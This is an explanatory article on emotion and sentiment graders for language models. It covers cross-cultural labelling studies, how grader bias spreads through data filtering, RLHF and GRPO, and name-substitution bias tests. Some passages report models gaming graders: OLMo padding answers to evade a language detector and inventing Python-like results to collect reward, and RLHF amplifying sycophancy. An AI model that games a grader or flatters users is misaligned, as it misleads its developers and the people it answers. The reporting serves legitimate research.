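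The team collected the questions in English and translated them into Spanish, German, Arabic, Amharic and Hindi with Google Translate. Native speakers checked the translations and made a few corrections, for example to gender and expressions of time in Amharic. At least five people in each country then labelled each event as joy, fear, sadness, anger, guilt or neutral. Most labellers worked through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, but the team recruited the Ethiopian labellers locally. The majority vote became the country's label, and two more people voted if the first five produced no majority.

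The German label was neutral for 87 percent of the events, compared with 58 percent in the UAE and 50.5 percent in the United States. Anger was most common in Ethiopia, at 29.5 percent.

When one label is this common, raw agreement between countries means little. The highest agreement between any two countries was 55 percent, which Germany and the UAE reached. But two unrelated sets of labels with their shares of neutral would already match on 0.87 × 0.58, or about 50 percent of the events, through neutral alone. Kappa, which corrects for such luck, can therefore be no higher than about

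(0.55 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.1.

The German and Indian panels agreed on only 29 percent of the events, and the same figures show that they disagreed mainly about whether to report a feeling at all. The German panel named an emotion for only 13 percent of the events. The Indian panel can have chosen neutral for at most those 13 percent plus the 29 percent on which the two agreed, or 42 percent in total, so it named an emotion for at least 58 percent. Even if these include all 13 percent for which the German panel named one, the Indian panel named an emotion and the German panel chose neutral for at least 45 percent of the events.

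The researchers gave the same choice to eleven language models, in English and in the local language, with a prompt that began "You live in [country]". Developers have since replaced these models. The table shows the percentage of events for which each model's answer matched the country's label.

| Country | Best model | GPT-4, English prompt | GPT-4, local language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 72 | 51 | 50 |
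| United States | 65 | 60 | same as English |
| Mexico | 65 | 64 | 65 |
| UAE | 61 | 55 | 48 |
| Ethiopia | 54 | 54 | 29 |
| India | 41 | 40 | 40 |

A program that always answered "neutral" would score 87 percent on Germany, better than every model, and 58 percent on the UAE, better than GPT-4. Of the models, Ministral-8B, a small one from the French company Mistral, scored highest on Germany, the United States and the UAE, where neutral labels are common, but it matched only 39 percent of India's labels in English. It may have answered "neutral" more often than the other models.

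India's low scores have a different cause. With Hindi prompts, GPT-4's accuracy on India rose from 40 to 62 percent when the researchers asked only whether the reaction would be positive, negative or neutral, while its accuracy on Germany stayed near 50 percent. GPT-4 could often tell that an Indian reader would react negatively but named the wrong negative emotion. For Germany, most of its errors must have come from predicting an emotion where the labellers reported none.

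Naming the country had little effect on GPT-4's answers. In six of seven published examples, the model gave the same answer for all six countries. For example, it predicted anger in every country at parents who arrange a marriage without asking, but only the American and Emirati labels were anger; the other four were neutral. With English prompts, naming the country raised GPT-4's accuracy by zero to six points. *CULEMO* also reports a 21-point gain for GPT-4 in Hindi, but its tables show 40 percent with the country named and 41 percent without.

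### Culture, wording or too few people

Some of the differences between the countries must be cultural, since customs such as tipping differ. But the German label was "neutral" even for the news of being accepted as a medical student, which the other five countries labelled "joy". Most Germans would presumably feel something at this news, so the German labellers may have treated "neutral" as the default, or reserved the other labels for strong feelings.

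The wording may have added to the differences. The instruction in the models' Spanish prompt is to choose the emotion one feels "most often", while the English instruction is to choose the "best" emotion. The Hindi and Amharic prompts use words closer to "normal" for "neutral". If the human labellers saw the same words, an Indian reader who disliked an event could have avoided naming an emotion only by calling the event normal, and might have chosen anger instead.

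Translation could also have changed the events. One question asks about seeing a woman in "small pants", which could mean shorts, tight trousers or underwear, and each translation has to use one of these meanings. The multilingual collection BRIGHTER largely avoids translation by gathering texts in each language, but this means that readers in different countries don't judge the same events.

The list of labels also hides some differences. The instructions put shame under guilt, though cultures may differ in how they separate the two. The researchers regret leaving out surprise and disgust.

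Small panels are a further problem, because majority voting can exaggerate a difference. Suppose that each reader in a country has the same chance *p* of calling any event neutral. A panel of five then returns neutral with probability

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵.

This is 0.50 for *p* = 0.50 and 0.87 for *p* = 0.73. A 23-point gap between individual readers in two countries would become a 37-point gap between their majority labels, about the size of the published gap between the United States and Germany. The effect would be weaker with real events because some are clearer than others.

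A second panel in each country would show how much of the pattern repeats, and bilingual readers who answered in both languages would help separate the effect of language from that of nationality. Without these checks, the labels are weak evidence about national character. GPT-4 scored 54 percent in English and 29 percent in Amharic against the same human labels for Ethiopia, so the drop must come from how it handles Amharic rather than from a lack of information about Ethiopian customs.

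### Fifteen borrowed nationalities

Another design uses the writer's own account of the emotion as the standard. *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution* (Turdubaeva and Lee, 2026) uses ISEAR, a collection from the 1990s in which students around the world described events that had made them feel joy, fear, anger, sadness, disgust, shame or guilt. The descriptions are now all in English. The study uses 50 events per emotion from each of 15 countries, or 5,250 in all.

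They then told six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, to answer as a person from each of the 15 countries and name the main emotion they would feel. The models gave 472,500 answers in total. An answer counted as correct if it named the emotion for which the student had supplied the event.

The assigned nationality made almost no difference to GPT-4o's average accuracy, which ranged from 72 to 75 percent across the 15 personas. Accuracy varied far more with the writer's country, from 62 percent for events from China to 80 percent for events from Austria and Malawi. The small model Mistral 7B showed the same pattern. Its accuracy ranged from 62 to 64 percent across personas, but was 46 percent for events from China and 75 percent for events from Malawi.

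Turdubaeva and Lee report that matching the persona to the writer's country helped in some cases. When told to play a Chinese person, GPT-4o got 67 percent of the Chinese events right, five points above its average for those events. But across all 15 countries, its accuracy with matching personas averaged 74 percent, the same as its overall accuracy. Telling the model to play a national role did not give it anything like the in-group advantage that Elfenbein and Ambady found in people.

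Confusing guilt with shame was among the most frequent errors, and the direction depended on the model. GPT-4o identified 81 percent of the guilt events but only 55 percent of the shame events, while Claude identified 79 percent of the shame events and 47 percent of the guilt events. The two models might therefore disagree about which emotion they were grading in the same apologetic reply, whatever the reader's country. The models also labeled many other unpleasant events as sadness, especially Mistral, which identified 95 percent of the sad events but was right only 39 percent of the time when it answered "sadness".

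Some Chinese examples suggest a cultural explanation. One student felt shame after failing an exam through laziness, and most of the non-Chinese personas answered guilt. Another was angry that South Korea had won more gold medals than China, and every persona, including the Chinese one, answered joy. Joy fits only if the reader ignores which side the writer was on, and the prompt did not mention the writer's nationality.

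The low scores on China may have other explanations. The descriptions from China may be shorter or more awkwardly translated than those from Austria, and the students wrote them decades ago. No one asked present-day readers in the 15 countries to label the events, so the study cannot show whether a persona resembles the people it is meant to represent.

The countries also rank differently than in *CULEMO*. GPT-4o was right on 78 percent of the events from India, 73 percent of those from the United States and 69 percent of those from Sweden, while in *CULEMO* India was the country that models matched worst. But GPT-4o had to identify what an Indian student felt, whereas models in *CULEMO* had to predict how Indian labellers would react to events that other people chose. A single score for how well a model "understands India" would therefore depend heavily on the test.

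### Friendliness and pride in three countries

Bhattacharyya and colleagues compared the models with people, using an existing survey by the psychologist Cristina Salvador and colleagues of 198 adults in the United States, 197 in Mexico and 203 in Chile. All the Americans were white and non-Hispanic, a group the study calls European Americans. The participants imagined talking with friends and family about four situations: doing well on a test, doing badly on one, and hearing good or bad news about people close to them. They rated from 1 to 6 how strongly they would express each emotion on a list.

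The survey distinguished two kinds of social emotion. Engaging emotions, such as friendly feelings, closeness, guilt and shame, tie people to one another. Disengaging emotions, such as pride, self-esteem, anger and frustration, assert the individual. The Mexicans and Chileans expressed engaging emotions more strongly than disengaging ones, and the European Americans did the opposite.

Six models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek R1, each answered the same questions 190 times in the role of a person from each country. The prompts were in English for the American role and in Spanish for the other two. All six models expressed engaging emotions more strongly in every role, which matched the Latin American pattern and reversed the European American one. The match is not good evidence that the models have learned anything about Mexico or Chile, because a model that ignored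 the role and always expressed friendliness more strongly would produce the same result.

Five of the six models also attributed stronger engaging emotions to the European American than to the Latin Americans, again the reverse of what people reported. The models' ratings were especially high for pleasant engaging emotions such as closeness. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences is partly responsible, because it rewards models for being warm and agreeable to the user. They did not test this, for instance by comparing a model before and after such training.

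The models' answers also varied too little. The researchers measured variety with the effective number of ratings in use,

*N* = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ is the share of answers that give rating *i*. *N* is 6 if all six ratings are equally common and 1 if every answer is the same. For the United States, it averaged 4.94 among people and 2.79 among models. For Mexico and Chile, it was 5.26 among people and about 3.3 and 3.2 among models. A higher sampling temperature, a setting that makes a model's choices more random, did not bring the models reliably closer to the human pattern. Qwen 3 became more varied but matched people less well.

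The prompts explain part of the mismatch. All six models came closer to the human results overall when the Mexican and Chilean prompts were in English. When the researchers asked directly which nationality would be more expressive, four of the six models chose the Latin Americans, matching the survey, though most models' ratings had implied the opposite. But when the models had to choose between an engaging and a disengaging emotion for the European American, five still chose the engaging one more often. GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek chose it only about 55 percent of the time, and Gemini switched to choosing the disengaging one more often.

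The human survey covered only four situations, and people may not behave as they say they would. The Americans were on average more than ten years older than the Mexicans and Chileans, although the survey found no systematic effect of age. Because the study asked models what a person would express, it measures their expectations, not how accurately they classify the emotion in a text.

Even so, all six models got the main pattern backwards in the European American role, and their answers varied least in that role. This is a problem for the usual argument that language models respond as Western people do because they learn mostly from English and Western text. If that were the full explanation, the European American role should have been the easiest.

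The claim may still hold for what models know. Bhattacharyya and colleagues note that much earlier work found models closest to Western readers, and GPT-4's poor results in Amharic are consistent with this. But knowing more about Americans does not make a model react as they do. A language-model judge with the same friendly default might underrate replies that express pride or frustration for American as well as Mexican readers, so its developers would need to check it against American readers too.

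## How a grader's error passes into generated text

A judge that underrates pride, or a classifier that wrongly detects anger in a dialect, harms a chatbot's users only when a developer acts on its scores. With a few simplifying assumptions, arithmetic can show which errors then reach the text that users see, and how strongly they affect it. These results are derived for an idealised system, and only experiments can show how closely real systems follow them. Most of those experiments have used graders of correctness, toxicity or general preference, not emotion.

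### Where developers act on the scores

A grader's error can enter as early as the training data. When a developer uses a classifier to remove text that scores as too angry, the model trains on less of any style the classifier misreads as angry. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) lists data filtering among the ways to make a model fairer, but also warns that sentiment can be a poor stand-in for the harm a developer wants to prevent.

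A grader can also steer the model while it writes. The model chooses each word from a set of candidates, and the grader lowers the probability of candidates that would lower the text's score. Small errors compound over a reply. If the grader makes each dialect form 10 percent less likely, a reply with ten such forms becomes about 0.35 times as likely as before (0.9¹⁰).

In best-of-N, the model writes several drafts and the grader picks one. Suppose the model uses each of two styles for half its drafts, all the drafts are equally good, and the grader scores one style slightly lower. A draft in that style wins only if all the drafts are in it. With eight drafts, this happens in about one of every 256 requests. Real drafts also differ in quality, so a small grading error matters less when those differences are large.

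Reinforcement learning changes the model by training it on the grader's scores, so the effect of a grader's error remains after the developer stops using the grader. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), for example, used a simulated user's emotion score as the reward.

Companies also use scores to help decide which model to release. Gallegos and colleagues note that a benchmark can steer development towards the people it represents, even if many other people will use the model.

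### What a measured gap contains

Let *p* be the share of replies that are truly angry, *a* the grader's false negative rate and *b* its false positive rate. The share that the grader flags is

*m* = *p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b*.

Call the difference between the flagged and the true share the net error, *e* = *m* − *p*. For two sets of replies,

*m*₂ − *m*₁ = (*p*₂ − *p*₁) + (*e*₂ − *e*₁).

The measured gap is the true gap plus the difference in net error. Take 1,000 replies in standard American English and 1,000 in African American English, with 100 truly angry replies in each set. The grader detects 80 percent of the angry replies in both. Its false positive rates are 25 and 60 percent, as Dorn and colleagues found for SpanEmo on tweets. It then flags

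80 + 0.25 × 900 = 305 replies in standard English and

80 + 0.60 × 900 = 620 replies in the dialect.

The measured gap is 31.5 percentage points, but the true gap is zero. A larger sample would not correct this error, because it would reduce only the variation due to chance, which is typically about two points with 1,000 replies in each set.

The grader is also bad at registering change. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of imperfect graders, write the same relation in a form equivalent to

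*m* = *b* + *Jp*, where *J* = 1 − *a* − *b*.

*J* is 0.55 for standard English and 0.20 for the dialect. If the developer eliminated every angry reply, the number of replies flagged would fall from 305 to 250 in standard English but only from 620 to 600 in the dialect. The developer might then conclude that the fix had failed for the dialect.

Anyone who knows the error rates can solve the formula for the true share: (0.62 − 0.60) / 0.20 = 0.10. But the answer is sensitive to the false positive rate. If that rate were 58 percent instead of 60, the same 620 flags would imply that 18 percent of the replies were angry.

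The error can lead a developer to release the wrong model. Suppose one model writes only standard English and 10 percent of its replies are angry, so the grader flags 30.5 percent of its replies. A second model writes 20 percent of its replies in the dialect, and none of its replies are angry. The grader flags 32 percent of them (0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 60), so a developer who wants the model with fewer angry replies mistakenly chooses the first.

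If the developer uses the same grader to filter training texts, 695 of the 1,000 standard texts and 380 of the 1,000 dialect texts remain. The dialect's share of the model's training data drops from 50 to 35 percent. Each set also keeps the 20 angry texts that the grader missed, which make up 2.9 percent of the remaining standard texts but 5.3 percent of the remaining dialect texts.

### How training enlarges a difference

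Reward models usually follow the Bradley-Terry model, in which the difference between two rewards is the logarithm of the odds that an annotator prefers one reply to the other. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) works through a case in which annotators' choices shift by 15 percentage points in a fifth of all comparisons. An even split between two kinds of reply becomes 53 to 47, which gives a reward gap of log(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12. The paper presents stress among annotators as a hypothetical cause, but the same algebra would apply if a fifth of the annotators misread a dialect.

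The developer then trains the policy to earn a high reward, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. It consists of a number β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, restate the known solution to this problem:

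new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β).

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", because the new probabilities must be rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose two replies differ only in style and start out equally likely. If the grader scores one of them 0.1 lower and β is 0.05, the odds of that reply are multiplied by exp(−0.1/0.05), or about 0.135, and its probability falls from 50% to about 12%.

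A stronger penalty reduces the effect. With β at 0.2, the split would be 38 to 62. In the annotator example, a β of 1 would reproduce the annotators' 53 to 47 split, while a β of 0.05 would give 92 to 8. A slight majority among annotators can therefore make the output nearly uniform, even if the reward model has learned their preferences perfectly.

A rare style loses fewer percentage points than a common one, but a larger share of its use. If the starting model used it in one reply in 50, the same reward gap of 0.1 would cut that to about one in 360. The average reply would hardly change, so a developer who checked only averages could easily miss the loss.

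The calculation assumes that every reply in the style loses the same amount. A pass-or-fail grader with the error rates from the example would still pass 38 percent of the dialect replies, compared with 69.5 percent of the others. If half the replies were in dialect at the start, the dialect's share in the ideal solution could not fall below about 35 percent, however small β was. Actual training might push the share lower, since avoiding the dialect may be easier to learn than distinguishing the dialect replies that pass.

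Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove more generally that a trait becomes more common exactly when replies that have it carry a higher average value of exp(reward / β) than replies that lack it. This can happen even when their average reward is lower. For example, if nine in ten replies with a trait score 0.1 below replies without it and one in ten scores 0.2 above, their average reward is 0.07 lower. Yet with β at 0.05, the trait's share would rise from 50 to 85 percent, almost all of it from the few high-scoring replies.

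They also tested the mechanism on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. For each question, they scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. They then had a reward model pick the best of several drafts. As the number of drafts increased, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others. The experiment supports the derivation for a trait other than emotion, and its evidence is more direct for choosing among drafts than for training.

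### When a bias cancels

If the grader subtracts the same amount *c* from the score of every reply to a given prompt, each reply's probability is multiplied by exp(−*c*/β). This factor is the same for all replies, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. Rafailov and colleagues state as a lemma that two reward functions lead to the same optimal policy if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt.

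A grader that sees the whole conversation may lower a reply's score because the user writes in African American English. If it lowers the score of every possible reply equally, training will not change how the chatbot answers that user. But if it lowers the score only of replies that use the dialect themselves, the chatbot learns to answer in standard English.

A shared penalty also cancels in best-of-N sampling and when a developer compares two models on the same prompts. It still affects the results of a filter with a fixed threshold, and in a comparison between groups of users it would make one group's conversations look angrier.

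A further exception applies to pass-or-fail graders when the penalty is large enough that every reply to a prompt fails. The replies then all get the same score, so the policy learns nothing from them. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about a grader that rejects everything from one subject area. By analogy, a chatbot whose grader failed every reply to users of a dialect would not learn to avoid those users, but they would miss any improvement that training brought to everyone else.

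A model can still learn from a grader that rejects almost every answer, as long as a few answers pass. Egashira and colleagues trained two small models on arithmetic with a grader that rejected any answer in English. Almost every answer failed at first. One model, Qwen, then learned to answer in Chinese, and the other, OLMo, learned to add repetitive English words that kept the language detector from identifying its answers as English. Both models then improved at arithmetic.

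### Small biases in GRPO

Many developers now train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method first used in DeepSeekMath, a mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The policy writes a group of replies to one prompt, and the method gives each reply an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose a group has eight equally good replies, four in each of two styles, and the grader gives one style 0.70 and the other 0.69. The average is 0.695 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so the advantages are +1 and −1. The advantages would be the same if the second style had scored 0.20.

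The result varies slightly with the software. Some programs compute the standard deviation with *n* − 1 instead of *n*, which gives about ±0.94. Many also add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.0001. With that constant, a gap of 0.01 between the styles still gives ±0.98, and only a gap about as small as the constant loses most of its effect.

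As the lower-scoring style becomes rarer, the method penalizes each remaining example more heavily. If only one of the eight replies is in that style, its advantage is −√7, or about −2.6, while the other seven get +0.38 each. Once a group contains no replies in that style, the method has nothing to compare and stops penalizing it.

Differences in quality between replies dilute the effect. If those differences alone gave the rewards a standard deviation of 0.1, a style gap of 0.01 would shift the advantages by only about 0.05 in either direction. The risk is greatest on prompts where the policy's replies are almost equally good, which may include much everyday conversation.

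Li, Jiang and colleagues describe a similar problem in a system that recommends films. When the reward is the share of people who suggested a film, a film suggested by one person in 40 can get the same advantage as one suggested by all 40. They call this a worst case and found that training with such rewards often went well.

Developers can leave out the division, as a variant called Dr. GRPO does, but the size of a bias then affects training again. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, tried this with a reward model as the grader. Their Llama model's win rate on a creative writing test, judged by GPT-4o, rose from 61 to 68 percent. On mathematics problems with exact pass-or-fail rewards, the division made little difference. This fits their explanation that the division magnifies unreliable differences between replies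 of similar quality.

### Bias and noise

A grader that makes random mistakes is less likely to put any one style at a disadvantage. If it wrongly flags calm replies equally often in both styles, it pushes the policy towards one style on some prompts and towards the other on others, and these effects roughly cancel over many prompts. According to the theory in *Rate or Fate?* (2026), random errors slow learning, with its speed proportional to *J*, and learning goes backwards only if *J* is negative, meaning the grader is worse than chance.

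Gupta and Joshi's review mostly supports this. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72 percent on a mathematics test although the grader reversed the rewards on 40 percent of the training questions, compared with 76 percent with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the grader reversed 30 percent, which the theory does not predict. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the pattern of a grader's errors matters more than their number, especially if the policy can learn to trigger them.

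Egashira and colleagues show that such patterns can have very different effects. One of their graders rewarded any answer that contained the word "python". OLMo learned to write Python-like code with invented results, and its accuracy fell to almost zero. Another grader rejected correct answers that used a common formatting mark. The models stopped using the mark and then, after a delay, learned arithmetic about as well as usual.

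For arithmetic, the second outcome is harmless. But a grader that mistakes a calm reply for an angry one also rejects a good answer because of its form, and the form the model stops using could be a dialect. The model's overall score would recover, so a developer who watched only that score would see a short delay and then a successful end to training.

Collecting more labels averages out annotators' independent mistakes (noise) but not a misreading they share (bias). Shared working conditions also make a large workforce less informative than its size suggests. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that if 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 and the judgments within a group have a correlation of 0.1, their labels provide only as much information as those of about 48 independent annotators.

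Noise in the labels can also turn into bias. If an annotator accidentally mislabels a phrase that appears only a few times in the training data, the grader may learn the wrong label and repeat the mistake every time a chatbot uses the phrase.

### Graders that learn from graded text

Developers increasingly use language models to label training data for other models. Rafailov and colleagues mention preference data for which people write only the instructions and a language model makes the comparisons. The practice is cheap and can improve quality; Niu and colleagues' US evaluators preferred GPT-4's emotion labels to the original human ones. But when one grader's labels are used to train another, its errors can pass to the new grader.

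In the example of the 2,000 replies, a new grader trained on the old one's labels would learn that 62 percent of dialect replies and 30.5 percent of the others are angry. Correct labels would not fully solve the problem if the new grader saw only replies that had passed the old one. Among those, 5.3 percent of the dialect replies are actually angry, compared with 2.9 percent of the others, so the new grader could still learn to treat the dialect as a sign of anger.

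The dialect would also become rarer with each round. If every new model reproduces the mix of styles in its training data, and the developer filters its output with the same grader before training the next one, the dialect's share would fall from 50 percent to 35, then 23, then 14. Fresh text from people would slow the decline, and most developers add some.

No one appears to have measured this loop for emotion graders. The closest evidence comes from models that grade themselves. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) examined training in which a model's confidence in its answer determines the reward, and found that errors in the reward built up during training. The reward became less accurate when the model agreed with itself more strongly on a wrong answer.

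Correcting the grader does not by itself undo the damage. Suppose training has turned an even split between two styles into 12 to 88, and the developer then switches to a perfectly fair grader and continues from the trained model. Both styles now earn the same reward, so exp(reward / β) multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, and the split stays at 12 to 88. To bring back the rarer style, the developer would have to return to the earlier model, add new text in that style, or reward it more than the other style for a while.

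## Sentiment scores as a measure of bias in generated text

Developers also use graders to check a language model for prejudice. They usually give the model prompts that differ only in a name, country or group, score its responses with a sentiment classifier, and compare the scores. If the model writes more positively about Iceland than about Libya, the scores should differ. But the responses often contain the word "Libya", and that word alone can change the score, so the scores can differ even when the model writes about both countries in the same way.

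### Bakers and accountants

Two papers established the method. *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2019) had language models continue prompts that mentioned demographic groups, and labelled the results by hand. *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) turned the comparison between groups into a counterfactual test with an exact measure of the gap in sentiment.

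Huang and colleagues tested how the sentiment of generated text changed when they varied the country, occupation or first name in the prompt. They used 10 countries, 29 occupations and 34 first names, and wrote ten sentence openings for each of the three attributes, such as "My friend is a/an ___, and we". They then sampled 1,000 continuations for each combination of opening and word. With GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, Google's sentiment service rated the sentences about a baker more positively than those about an accountant.

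One could count how many texts of each kind score above some cut-off, but the result would depend on the cut-off. The researchers therefore averaged over all cut-offs. If *S* and *S*′ are the scores of the two sets of texts, on a scale from 0 to 1, the Wasserstein-1 distance is

*W*₁ = average over all cut-offs τ from 0 to 1 of |P(*S* > τ) − P(*S*′ > τ)|.

Take only two texts for each job. The baker's score 0.6 and 0.9, and the accountant's score 0.4 and 0.7. With a cut-off between 0.4 and 0.6, both baker texts pass but only one accountant text does, a difference of 0.5. Between 0.6 and 0.7, one text of each kind passes. Between 0.7 and 0.9, one baker text passes and no accountant text does, which is again a difference of 0.5. The distance is

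*W*₁ = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.2.

In this case, the distance is 0.2, the difference between the averages of 0.75 and 0.55. But if the texts about one country scored 0.5 and 0.5 and those about another scored 0.1 and 0.9, the averages would be equal and the distance would be 0.4. The measure therefore also detects when a model writes about one group in extremes, but it does not show which group the model describes more negatively.

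The distance between GPT-2's texts about bakers and its texts about accountants was 0.13. With 1,000 texts on each side and evenly spread scores, chance alone would produce about 0.014. The results for countries are harder to generalise, because Huang and colleagues tried a long list and kept the countries that drew the most positive or most negative text. Their selection included Syria, Iraq and Libya as well as Denmark, Iceland and Finland, so the average distance is a poor guide to a typical pair of countries. Not every gap is unfair, either. A model trained on news may write about war more often after "Libya" because the news did. The researchers left it to others, such as lawmakers, to decide which differences are acceptable.

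### A classifier that cannot see names

Because sentiment classifiers have biases of their own, Huang and colleagues scored the texts with Google's sentiment service, a BERT classifier trained on film reviews, and a simple word count. If a text contains *p* words from a list of positive opinion words and *n* from a negative list, its word-count score is *p*/(*p* + *n*), or 0.5 if it contains neither. "Libya is a beautiful country with terrible roads" would score 0.5, and replacing "Libya" with "Iceland" would not change the score.

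This protection reduces accuracy somewhat. The word count was right on 69.6 percent of a standard set of film reviews, compared with 92.7 percent for BERT. On 100 generated sentences, the word count's scores correlated at 0.67 with human ratings, compared with 0.75 for Google's service and 0.79 for BERT.

People also rated 100 sentences from a model trained on news, 50 beginning "Libya is" and 50 beginning "Iceland is". The distance between the two sets of ratings was 0.29, while chance would produce an average distance of at most about 0.08 with samples of this size. Unless the raters were reacting to the country names, much of the difference was in what the model wrote.

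The team then trained its models to reduce such gaps. One method penalised differences in predicted sentiment when a word such as "designer" replaced "accountant", and another penalised differences in the model's internal representation of the text. Both reduced the gaps but also made the generated text less relevant to the prompt. For occupations in the news model, the share of continuations related to the prompt fell from 17.9 percent to 8.4 percent with the strongest sentiment penalty and to 5.9 percent with the strongest reported version of the other penalty. At an even more extreme setting, the model produced almost the same text about a sheriff and a designer.

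A biased classifier would make this kind of training riskier. If the classifier gave a lower score to every sentence containing "Libya", a model could equalize its scores for Libya and Iceland only by writing more positively about Libya.

*LangFair* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) describes a free software package, by developers at the US health company CVS Health, that makes the test easy to run. The package creates pairs of prompts that differ in gender or race, collects a model's responses, and calculates sentiment gaps using Huang and colleagues' method. Users can supply their own classifier, but the default is VADER, which combines a list of emotionally weighted words with some rules about context. Most names have no score in a word list, but names that are also ordinary words, such as Joy or Grace, can affect the result.

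### What a name does to a classifier

An earlier test of this kind examined classifiers instead of language models. Kiritchenko and Mohammad ran 8,640 template sentences through 219 systems, and more than 75 percent tended to give higher scores to sentences about one gender or race. Differences by race were more widespread than differences by gender, and in some systems they reached 0.34.

Template sentences such as "Alonzo feels angry" are unlike most of what people post. *A Study of Nationality Bias in Names and Perplexity* (Barriere and Cifuentes, 2024) instead used 8,891 random English tweets. Software found people's names in the tweets and replaced them with common names from a chosen country, producing 50 variants of a tweet for each country. The researchers then ran the variants through four popular Twitter classifiers, for sentiment, emotion, hate speech and offensive language. The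 table shows the percentage change in the number of tweets given each label, compared with the originals.

| Names from | Anger | Optimism | Joy | Sadness | Negative sentiment | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | +2.7 | +0.6 | −2.1 | +6.4 | +5.4 | +23.5 |
| United States | +4.0 | −0.5 | −2.3 | +6.5 | +5.0 | +22.0 |
| France | −2.5 | −5.1 | +0.9 | +3.8 | +7.7 | +10.5 |
| India | +8.7 | −6.1 | −2.5 | +5.0 | +7.9 | +10.0 |
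| Turkey | +4.8 | −11.9 | +0.2 | +1.7 | +6.8 | +7.5 |
| Morocco | +60.3 | −33.2 | −9.0 | −17.4 | +4.2 | +2.0 |

Moroccan names raised the number of anger labels by 60 percent and cut the number of optimism labels by a third. Names from the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, Australia and South Africa raised the number of hate-speech labels by 21 to 23.5 percent.

These changes are relative, and their absolute sizes differ greatly. The emotion classifier gives every tweet one of four labels, so gains in some labels must equal losses in others. The reported changes roughly balance if about 18 percent of the original tweets were labelled angry, in which case Moroccan names would have raised that share to about 29 percent. Hate speech was much rarer. British names reduced the number of non-hateful tweets by only 0.2 percent, so the 23.5 percent increase in tweets flagged as hateful amounts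 to about two extra flags per thousand tweets.

Every substitution also made the sentiment labels more negative, even with British names. Barriere and Cifuentes suspect that the classifier is affected by slightly unnatural wording in the altered tweets, as might happen when a random name replaces a famous footballer's. They consider comparisons between countries more reliable than comparisons with the original tweets. Moroccan names still produced 56 percent more anger labels than British names (1.603/1.027) and 34 percent fewer optimism labels.

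The choice of classifier changes which group seems to be at a disadvantage. Moroccan names added fewer negative sentiment labels than British names, but they shifted the sentiment classifier's underlying probabilities further toward negative. Indian names caused the largest shift. A developer who looked only at the labels might conclude that Moroccans were treated slightly better than the British, although the probabilities suggest the opposite.

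Barriere and Cifuentes propose that familiarity explains part of the pattern. A name that was rare in the model's pretraining text raises a tweet's perplexity, and the sentiment classifier tends to rate more surprising text as less positive. Among variants of the same tweet, perplexity and the probability of positive sentiment had a weak correlation of −0.14, which accounts for about 2 percent of the variation.

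The names' unfamiliarity also does little to explain the jump in anger. Among Moroccan names, perplexity had almost no correlation with anger (0.02), and less familiar names made optimism more likely. Moroccan names as a group could still be so unfamiliar that differences among them hardly matter. But the classifier may also have learned to associate these names with angry tweets, and the study did not test this.

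The familiarity account has better support for whole languages. The researchers machine-translated the tweets into Basque and Maori, which they treated as unknown to the classifiers. The correlations between perplexity and negative sentiment were 0.25 and 0.35 in the translations, compared with −0.11 in English.

### Matched sentences in four other languages

Developers who test chatbots in other languages also need classifiers for those languages, and these may be worse. For *Bias Beyond English* (2023), Goldfarb-Tarrant, Lopez and colleagues worked with native speakers to adapt Kiritchenko and Mohammad's templates to Japanese, Chinese, Spanish and German. The German set, for example, compares a conversation with "him" to one with "the Turk". They trained sentiment classifiers on Amazon reviews, using the same type of model, amount of data and subject matter for each language.

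The classifiers in the other four languages were generally more biased than the English ones. The bias was not always against women or minorities, and men often got the lower scores. Classifiers built on pre-trained language models were less biased overall than simpler ones trained on the reviews alone.

The averages again hid important differences. The simple German classifier often changed its rating from very positive to very negative when the person in the text was changed to a member of a minority. The pre-trained one made many smaller changes, which partly cancelled out because some favoured the minority. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues measured bias by averaging signed differences, so a classifier that made equal errors in both directions would score zero. Developers should therefore check individual pairs as well as the average.

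### How much of the gap belongs to the classifier

When a name remains in the scored text, the name itself can cause the difference in net error described in the previous section. The effect depends on how often the name appears. In Huang and colleagues' news model, 23 percent of the continuations for countries mentioned a country from the test. Suppose a classifier lowers the score of any text containing "Libya" by 0.1, and 23 percent of the continuations repeat the name. This adds 0.023 to the average gap if the developer scores only the continuations, or the full 0.1 if the developer scores the prompt along with each continuation.

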